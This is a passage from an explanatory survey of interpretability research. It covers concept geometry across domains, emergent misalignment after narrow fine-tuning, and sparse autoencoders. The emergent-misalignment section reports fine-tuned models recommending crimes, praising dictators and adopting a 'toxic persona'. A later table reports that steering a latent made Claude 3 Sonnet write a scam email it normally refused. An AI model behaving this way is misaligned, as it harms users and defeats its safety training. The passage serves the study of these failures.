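| Cold to hot, 8 to 55 °C | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Cold to boiling, 8 to 100 °C | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 2) |
| Hot to boiling, 55 to 100 °C | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

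The six water moves form 15 pairs. "Icy to boiling" and "cold to hot" are parallel, with a cosine of 1, while "icy to cold" and "hot to boiling" are perpendicular. All 15 pairs have the same cosines as the matching Celsius pairs, so the rank correlation between the two sets of cosines is 1. But every water move is perpendicular to its Celsius counterpart.

If we pair the concepts wrongly by swapping 8 and 55 °C, the correlation falls to −0.27, but if we swap 8 and 100 °C, it is still 0.63. Wrong pairings can produce correlations this high partly because many moves share a concept. For example, "icy to hot" and "icy to boiling" both subtract the vector for icy water. Even if all concept vectors were perpendicular and equally long, two moves with the same starting point would have a cosine of 0.5, while two with no shared concept would have a cosine of 0. This pattern is present in both domains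 however we pair the concepts. A correlation is therefore evidence of a relation only if it is well above the correlations for shuffled pairings.

### Water words and thermometer readings

The main experiment used gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with 26 layers, and 18 expressions for water, each with a nominal temperature, such as −10 °C for ice. Cowley and colleagues put the expressions on three scales from cold to hot, such as ice to steam and icy water to boiling water. This gave 49 moves between expressions and 1,176 pairs of moves.

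At layer 10, the correlation between water and Celsius was 0.62. Shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, and 95% of them were below 0.41. The real pairing also had a significantly higher correlation than the shuffled ones at the eight other layers tested.

The mean cosine between matching moves at layer 10 was 0.07, which rules out a constant offset like the one in word analogies. If every temperature vector were its water vector plus the same vector f, f would cancel in each subtraction, and matching moves would be identical. The model also doesn't have a single "warmer" direction within either domain. Pairs of water moves had an average cosine of 0.16, and pairs of Celsius moves 0.24, although every move goes from colder to warmer.

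Transformers can learn a constant offset between domains under other conditions. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a one-layer network on two sets of entities with the same relations among them. A special token linked each entity to its counterpart in the other set. The network learned to find the counterpart by adding roughly the same vector each time. Unlike the water words and temperatures, these entities had no other meaning, and the training included matching each one to its counterpart.

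The number vectors could reflect how temperatures are written instead of how hot they are. In Celsius, for instance, all four words with a temperature below zero are frozen forms of water, so the model might match frozen things with minus signs. The Fahrenheit results make this unlikely, because none of the 18 temperatures is negative on that scale and the correlation was again 0.62.

Showing that the relation between the domains caused the match is harder. Two accurate maps of a city agree even if neither mapmaker has seen the other's map. Similarly, the water words and the numbers may each be arranged by temperature, and the arrangements would match even if the model learned them separately. Shuffling the pairs doesn't test this, because it destroys the order of the scale. A useful control would compare the water words with an unrelated scale, such as ages or prices. If that correlation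 were just as high, the result would show only that the model arranges ordered concepts in similar ways.

### Arguments as war, ideas as food

Metaphors are a harder test, because most of them don't follow a scale. Cowley and colleagues used three that the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson popularised: argument is war, ideas are food, and importance is size. They paired "attack" with "criticise", "digest" with "comprehend" and "microscopic" with "trivial". All the training texts used the words literally, so "attack" meant an armed assault, and phrases such as "a half-baked idea" didn't appear.

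They also compared five professions that share the same six roles. For example, a doctor, patient and clinic correspond to a lawyer, client and law firm. To see whether the results depended on the model, they repeated everything with OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B at the same relative depths. The last three columns show the number of layers where the real pairing did significantly better than shuffled ones (p < 0.05).

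| Comparison | Matched pairs | Mean cosine of matching moves, Gemma layer 10 | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and Celsius | 18 | 0.07 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Importance and size | 9 | 0.23 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Argument and war | 11 | 0.12 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas and food | 12 | 0.11 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Cowley and colleagues describe the directions of matching moves as almost unrelated, which is less accurate for the metaphors than for temperature. At layer 10, 95% of shuffled pairings gave a mean cosine below 0.12 for importance and size, and below 0.08 for the other two metaphors, so matching moves share more of their direction than expected by chance. If a cosine of 0.23 came from a single common direction, that direction could account for almost half the length of each move, since 0.48 × 0.48 is 0.23. "Bigger" and "more important"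 may therefore share a direction as well as a similar arrangement. Removing the shared component from both domains and repeating the test would show how much of the match depends on it.

Only two of the 10 pairs of professions passed in Gemma: medicine with dentistry, and law with teaching. Two or three pairs passed in the larger models. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, much higher than the 0.62 for temperature, but about 15% of the shuffled pairings had correlations at least as high. Shuffled correlations are high here because there are only six roles, so more than half of all pairs of moves share a role, compared with about a fifth in the temperature experiment.

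Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are also too similar to each other. Vectors from different professions had an average cosine of 0.76 at layer 10, not far below the 0.87 within one profession, and their other similarities may hide the match between roles. Matching moves in different professions, such as "doctor to patient" and "lawyer to client", had a mean cosine of 0.36, and all ten pairs of professions were above the level for shuffled roles. An ordinary search for shared directions would therefore find the relation between professions more easily than comparing arrangements does.

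### Weak vectors and a fragile metaphor

Steering with an accurate vector should make the concept appear in the output. Cowley and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 2. Vectors for the water words averaged between 1.09 and 1.70, depending on the layer, but the Celsius vectors averaged 0.19 to 0.50. At layer 10, 40% of the Celsius vectors and 23% of the Fahrenheit vectors scored above 0.5.

Many of the number vectors therefore don't make the model state the right temperature. They may still hold an approximate position on the scale, which is enough for the comparison. The temperature results at layers 5, 10 and 15 stayed significant after the researchers removed the 20% of word–temperature pairs that steered worst. Qwen's vectors steered worse than those of the other two models, but its arrangements matched about as often as theirs.

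The result for ideas and food is much weaker. In Gemma, it was no longer significant at layer 10 after the researchers removed a single pair, "swallow" and "accept", which had a steering score of zero. It disappeared at every layer after they removed the weakest 40% of pairs. In Qwen, it disappeared after the first removal. Cowley and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of concepts. But argument and war gave clearer results with equally few pairs, so the models may have a weaker link between ideas and food.

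The results also depend on how similarity is measured. When Cowley and colleagues compared the concept vectors directly instead of the moves, temperature and importance still passed at every layer in Gemma, while argument and ideas failed at every layer. They conclude that subtraction is necessary to remove unrelated meaning. That explanation is reasonable, but it means a negative result with one measure doesn't show that the domains are arranged differently.

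Someone also has to choose the pairing before the test. Twelve concepts can be matched with twelve others in 479 million ways, too many for Cowley and colleagues to try. Their method can test whether "digest" belongs with "comprehend" as part of a proposed list, but it can't discover the list. A significant result means that few random pairings do as well as the proposed one, but a better pairing may still exist.

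### Whether the model uses the match

Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the models use these arrangements. They suggest that comparing matching arrangements takes little computation, because a simple map can turn one into the other. In the four-dimensional example, a matrix that swaps the first two coordinates with the last two turns every water move into its Celsius counterpart. An attention layer could apply such a matrix, but a model with two matching arrangements may never do so.

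In one well-studied case, a model represents two related quantities in different directions and aligns them to compare them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the number of characters so far in the line with the line's width. It represents both quantities along curves in the residual stream, where the directions for a character count and a line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. The matrices of one attention head transform these directions so that the best-matching pairs have a cosine of nearly 1. In those pairs, the count is slightly below the width, so the head responds when the end of the line is near.

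Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the part of the vector that represents the character count with the average for a different count, and the model's prediction about the line break changed. To get similar evidence for temperature, researchers would need to find an attention head or other component that aligns the water words with the numbers, then change the water vector and check whether the model's answer about temperature changes. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, did something comparable within a single domain by moving vectors along a curve for time in Llama 2 7B, which influenced the release years the model gave for songs, films and books.

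Without such an experiment, similar arrangements are poor evidence of similar computation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example with small networks. Two networks that both calculate whether a sum is odd or even can look less similar to each other than either does to a network that calculates something much simpler.

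### What a search for one direction would miss

A researcher who looked only for shared directions would probably conclude that the water words and the temperatures are unrelated. In the example with four dimensions, a readout that uses only the two Celsius coordinates gives 0 for every water word. The test that found decoders shared by several relations would not detect the connection for the same reason. Steering would not reveal it either, because shifting the vector for 1 °C by the move from icy to boiling water gives (2, 2, 1, 1), whose last two coordinates are still those of 1 °C.

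Cowley and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for shared features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features. Some other pairs shared only a general feature. Ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet all shared a feature for winter weather and clothing with their temperatures, but that feature doesn't distinguish −10 °C from 0 °C.

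A direction for metaphor wouldn't reveal these arrangements either. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) found directions in seven models that separate literal sentences, such as "The skin is dry", from metaphorical ones, such as "The wit is dry". Steering along them changed how the models classified sentences. But a direction that marks a sentence as metaphorical doesn't specify that "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "defend" to "justify".

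Even the distinction between literal and metaphorical meaning may not have one direction for all words. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared literal and metaphorical uses of "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy" and found a different direction for each word. Adding the direction for "cold" to a sentence about a sharp tone made the model continue with temperatures such as "below zero" instead of using the literal meaning of "sharp".

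## Narrow fine-tuning that changes many behaviours through one direction

When researchers moved "winter" towards "beautiful" in Gemma 3, the model also became more likely to call winter kind. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples, can have similar side effects, even though nobody chooses a direction to add. If the examples shift the model along a direction that many answers depend on, its behaviour can also change on unrelated questions.

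### From insecure code to advice about crime

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such training can make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes answers that are harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.

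They also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code itself can't explain the effect. The two training sets differ mainly in what they imply about the answerer's intentions.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes nonsense. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. The 6% rate is therefore the better measure of how far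 the effect spreads.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on each set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than training on insecure code, while training on correct answers in the same fields caused none. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

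### One direction in several fine-tuned models

Many narrow training sets produce the same broad misalignment, which suggests that they change the model in a similar way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a common direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They subtracted the mean of a fine-tuned model's vectors for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned answers. Adding the resulting vector could induce misalignment, and removing it could reduce misalignment.

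In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated this for models fine-tuned on different data and report that the resulting directions mostly had cosines above 0.8. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report that a direction from one fine-tuned model also suppressed misalignment in another.

Wang and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions on GPT-4o's vectors for ordinary text, then measured how much each direction's activity on 44 test questions increased after fine-tuning. They steered the original GPT-4o with 1,000 of the directions whose activity had increased and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

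The strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" direction. Adding it to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad answers. The increase in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

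Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the fine-tuned models also share the parts that write to such a direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each model, they ranked 368 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, by how far each head moved the original model's vector along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

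They then let each fine-tuned model answer questions with the outputs of its own top five heads replaced by those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 23% | 34% |
| Financial | 51% | 13% | 55% |
| Sports | 42% | 11% | 43% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir put the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, they restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on the model's preference between two answers. The test used only nine questions. The medical model also wrote all the answers used to define the three directions, which may have made the directions more alike.

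### Why a general change can be the easier one

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. A small example shows why training may not find that solution. Let s be a shift along an existing direction that affects answers in many fields, and t a shift along one that affects only medical answers. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer are

medical: −3 + 3s + t

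financial: −3 + 1.5s

political: −3 + s.

Before training, s and t are 0, so the log-odds of a bad answer are −3 in each field, and 5% of answers are bad. We now train only on bad medical answers. A change in s affects the medical log-odds three times as much as the same change in t, so gradient descent moves s three times as far. When s = 1.8 and t = 0.6, the medical log-odds reach +3, and 95% of medical answers are bad.

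| | s | t | s² + t² | Bad medical answers | Bad financial answers | Bad political answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Narrow solution | 0 | 6 | 36 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Gradient descent | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 95% | 43% | 23% |

Both solutions fit the training data equally well, but the squared size of the narrow change is ten times as large. The loss does not penalize the bad financial and political answers, because the training set has no questions about money or politics. Hinton's family-tree network benefited from the same mechanism, since a weight that helped with one family also helped with the other.

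The result depends on the shared direction having the larger effect. If we swap the weights 3 and 1 in the medical formula, gradient descent ends at s = 0.6 and t = 1.8, and only 8% of political answers are bad. So whether narrow fine-tuning changes other behaviours depends on how strongly the original model links the shared direction to the behaviour in the training data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares general and narrow solutions in language models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution was much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. In the example above, a solution is efficient if a small change in s and t lowers the loss a lot. The example doesn't cover stability, which in this context usually means that the loss stays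 low after small changes to the weights.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, trying to reach a less general solution. No run was clearly better aligned on other questions than another run with the same or higher training loss. But every run minimised the same loss, which doesn't penalise a general change, so the training did little to favour a narrow solution.

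Wang and colleagues found further evidence that a general change is easy to learn. They rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers it wrote itself, rather than giving it bad answers to copy. A reward is a single number per answer, so it contains far less information than a written example, but misalignment still spread to other questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has.

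### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested this idea by looking for the representation in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference between the model's vectors must come from the description of the speaker.

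Nadaf kept the four main directions of these differences for each of four fields, including code and sport. The resulting subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. About 82% of the shared part lay outside the corresponding subspace for writing style, though this doesn't mean that every difference between speakers is about recklessness.

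Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's vectors throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing a random subspace instead made no difference. Adding a vector from the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. We would expect this if the narrow behaviour depends on the shared subspace, as it mostly does in the example. But Nadaf therefore didn't produce a model with only the narrow behaviour, and the removal might have worked just because it stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The results come from one model.

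Even if the direction existed before fine-tuning, fine-tuning could change it for different reasons. Wang and colleagues think that models learn various characters from their training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens the ones that make bad answers more likely. On this account, bad medical advice and recommending crimes are linked because the same kind of character would do both. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) instead emphasises the angles between features. According to a summary by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), it found that training data is more likely to cause misalignment if the data's features lie close to toxic ones. Features could lie close together because they have related meanings or because the model packed them tightly.

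### When the directions differ

The high cosines between misalignment directions came from similar training sets. The bad medical, financial and sports advice datasets all consist of user questions followed by harmful advice. Li and colleagues compared these directions with ones from other kinds of data, in Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
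| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The fifth row isolates the effect of format because the advice is the same. Across the models and datasets tested, code also caused about half as much misalignment as ordinary conversation with the same content.

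Low cosines alone don't prove that the models become misaligned in different ways, because a mean difference can also reflect unrelated properties such as topic and style. Li and colleagues therefore removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, when it should have fallen if both models relied on the same direction. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment to 1.3%.

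Removing a direction can increase misalignment because it sets the vector's component along that direction to zero. If the component was −2, pointing away from misalignment, removing it has the same effect as adding 2. The insecure-code direction may therefore have helped keep the medical model aligned.

Misalignment also spread unevenly across questions. Li and colleagues used the original model's vectors to measure how similar each test question was to the training questions. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were more similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. In the worked example, the shared direction likewise affects financial answers more than political ones.

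*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject was often a bad tutor in others. Misalignment fell much more when the task changed, for example from tutoring to writing critiques, than when the subject changed.

Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply give the model an evil character. When they told models to be evil in a prompt instead, harmfulness was no longer consistently related to similarity to the training data, although in Olmo the relationship was about as strong as with fine-tuning. This result is evidence against a uniform change of character, but prompting and fine-tuning could still act through the same direction to different degrees on different questions.

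### Several directions behind one score

A single misalignment rate can combine different behaviours. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while a direction for sarcasm and satire did make it less accurate. The ten directions were more similar to each other than random directions are, but too different to be copies of a single direction.

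Different training data also activated different mixtures of these directions. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened the directions for sarcasm, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice strengthened a direction for understatement. No fine-tuned model behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered along any single direction.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour often differed in which behaviours had changed. Someone who finds one direction that lowers the overall rate should therefore check each behaviour separately.

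### Which models show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

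Smaller models, such as Qwen2.5-3B, do become misaligned when trained on other data. Vetter and colleagues found the effect in all four models they tested, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters, after training on bad medical, legal or security answers. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but that about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on medical data.

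The timing of misalignment is harder to reconcile with the idea that a general change is the easiest way to learn the task. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open models that became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. In the worked example, by contrast, medical and political answers get worse together.

The two can be compatible if the broad behaviour starts out much rarer. If bad political answers started at log-odds of −8, the same shift of s = 1.8 would raise their rate only from 0.03% to 0.2%. A test with a few hundred questions would probably miss this increase, and further training could make it visible. Wang and colleagues observed something similar when they varied the share of bad answers in the training data. The toxic persona direction became more active at a share of 5%, while the misalignment score was still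 zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Some apparent changes may come from superficial properties of the data. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on correct code almost eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found rapid recovery at first, but traced it largely to a difference in answer length between the good and bad examples. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Recovery after a few examples is therefore weak evidence that training has reversed a shift along a misalignment direction, unless the two sets of examples match in length.

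### Directions a model can use and directions it does use

Adding a vector shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the fine-tuned model may produce the behaviour in another way. Suppose a model gives a bad answer whenever a + b is greater than 1, where a and b are the strengths of two perpendicular features. Fine-tuning raises a from 0 to 1.5 and leaves b at 0. Adding 1.5 along the direction for b makes the original model give bad answers too. But removing that direction from the fine-tuned model changes nothing, because b was already 0.

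Vetter and colleagues tested both kinds of intervention on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They used sparse autoencoders to select about 30 candidate directions per model, based on how much each direction's activity had changed and whether its apparent meaning was relevant. One direction in Gemma 3, associated with attempts to make the assistant "evil" or "uncensored", raised misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning itself.

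The directions that induced the most misalignment in the original Qwen and Gemma 2 models did not suppress it consistently across the versions fine-tuned on medical, legal and security answers. Another direction in Gemma 2, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% for all three kinds of training data.

The amount by which fine-tuning increased a direction's activity also didn't correlate with how well steering worked. The directions Vetter and colleagues chose for their apparent meaning induced far more misalignment than random ones from the same set of strongly changed directions, but only 20% of the chosen directions induced any. To find out which of these directions a particular fine-tuned model relies on, researchers have to remove each one from that model and measure the model's behaviour again.

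## Splitting overlapping directions with sparse autoencoders

Vetter and colleagues took their candidate directions from sparse autoencoders, the main tool for separating features that share a model's dimensions. These networks build on earlier research into words with several meanings.

### Word senses as sums

"Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but an embedding such as GloVe gives it only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had:

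v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(match) + …

In their model of text, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it. If "tie" means clothing in 60% of its occurrences and a match in 40%, the overall average is 0.6 times the average for the clothing sense plus 0.4 times the average for the match sense. A linear function preserves that weighted sum, so the weights α are 0.6 and 0.4.

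Arora and colleagues tested this by creating artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one new token throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the token. With ten pairs, these vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

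The sum alone doesn't determine the sense vectors, because many sets of vectors have the same sum. For example, (3, 4) is (3, 0) + (0, 4) but also (1, 1) + (2, 3). Arora and colleagues therefore analysed all words together, looking for about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space such that each word's vector was roughly a weighted sum of at most five of them. A "clothing" direction then has to help make up the vectors for "trousers" and "blouse" as well as "tie". The five directions for "spring" were close to words about months, car suspension, flowers, creeks and warm weather, although the last one or two directions for a word were often wrong.

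### The sparse autoencoder

In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the same idea to the internal vectors of transformers. A sparse autoencoder first converts a vector x into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

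x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F.

Each of the F learned units is a latent, a word that leaves open whether the unit matches a feature the model itself uses. Latent i has a readout eᵢ, a constant cᵢ and a direction dᵢ. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases the loss for every active latent, and λ controls how strongly. Multiplying by the length |dᵢ| prevents training from reducing the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

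Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder to more powerful methods for finding sparse sums, partly because those methods might recover information that the model cannot use. An autoencoder has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

### Recovering three features from two dimensions

Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, using the directions (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), which are 120 degrees apart. Each of the autoencoder's three latents uses a different one of these directions as both its readout and its output direction. All constants are zero.

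| Feature present | Vector | Dot products with the three directions | Strengths after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (0.87, −0.5) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.87, −0.5) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The second coordinate responds to all three features, but each latent responds to only one.

The penalty helps training find these directions. A dictionary with four latents pointing right, left, up and down could also rebuild every vector exactly. It would represent feature 2 as 0.87 to the right plus 0.5 down, for a total strength of 1.37. Its total strength averages 1.24 over the three features, compared with 1 for the dictionary in the table.

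The penalty also makes the strengths too low. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the strength the autoencoder gives. The loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder gives 0.9 instead of 1. Templeton and colleagues believe that this shrinkage significantly harms performance.

### A neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

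Researchers first tried to avoid neurons with several unrelated meanings by training models in which few neurons were active at once, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. A small example shows why. Suppose the text always contains one of four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The model therefore predicts better when its neuron has two unrelated meanings, even though no directions overlap.

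Bricken and colleagues therefore left the transformer as it was and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its MLP vectors. They mainly studied one with 4,096 latents. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

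One of the researchers then rated latents and neurons at both weak and strong levels of activity, without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant the unit was quite easy to interpret, and 0 meant the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. In another test, a language model used a description of each unit to predict which output tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

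Patterns in the text could produce interpretable latents even if the transformer had learned little. To check this, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new autoencoder. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Training had evidently given the transformer structure beyond that of the text.

The dictionary still didn't fully describe the layer. Replacing the MLP's vectors with ones rebuilt from the dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, compared with 94.5% for the largest dictionary.

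### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream in the middle of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

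One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs. It responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme but did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 examples for each of four selected latents matched the latent's proposed meaning. It rated the examples with the strongest activity as highly consistent with that meaning, but weak activity was less specific. These four latents were easy cases, so a comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons is better evidence about the typical latent. Claude 3 Opus described each latent and neuron, then used the description to predict when it would be active. The predictions were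 significantly better for the latents. The latents also didn't correlate strongly with any single coordinate of the residual stream, so examining coordinates one at a time would have missed them.

For steering, the researchers fixed a latent's strength at a chosen multiple of the highest value they had observed.

| Latent | Strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times the maximum | The model described itself as the bridge |
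| Code error | 3 times the maximum | It invented an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 times the maximum | It ignored a real error and gave the intended output |
| Addition | 5 times the maximum | It claimed that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3 |
| Scam email | 10 times the maximum | It wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |

These strengths are far outside the normal range, so the results show that a direction can have these effects, but not that it usually does. Removing latents that are active at their normal strength gives better evidence of their usual effects. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" represented sadness and a wish to be alone.

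The researchers also made steering vectors by subtracting average vectors, using the same few examples they had used to find some of the latents. Most of these steering vectors failed to change the model's behaviour as expected. The comparison gave the autoencoder an advantage, because it had already learned from a huge amount of text, while subtracting averages usually requires many examples.

Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared roughly once per N tokens, where N is the number of latents in use. By this estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use for an even chance. Templeton and colleagues add that a combination of other latents may still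 represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Splitting into finer features

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts that smaller ones already capture. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" latent became two in the 4-million-latent dictionary and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues called this "feature splitting". One of their dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

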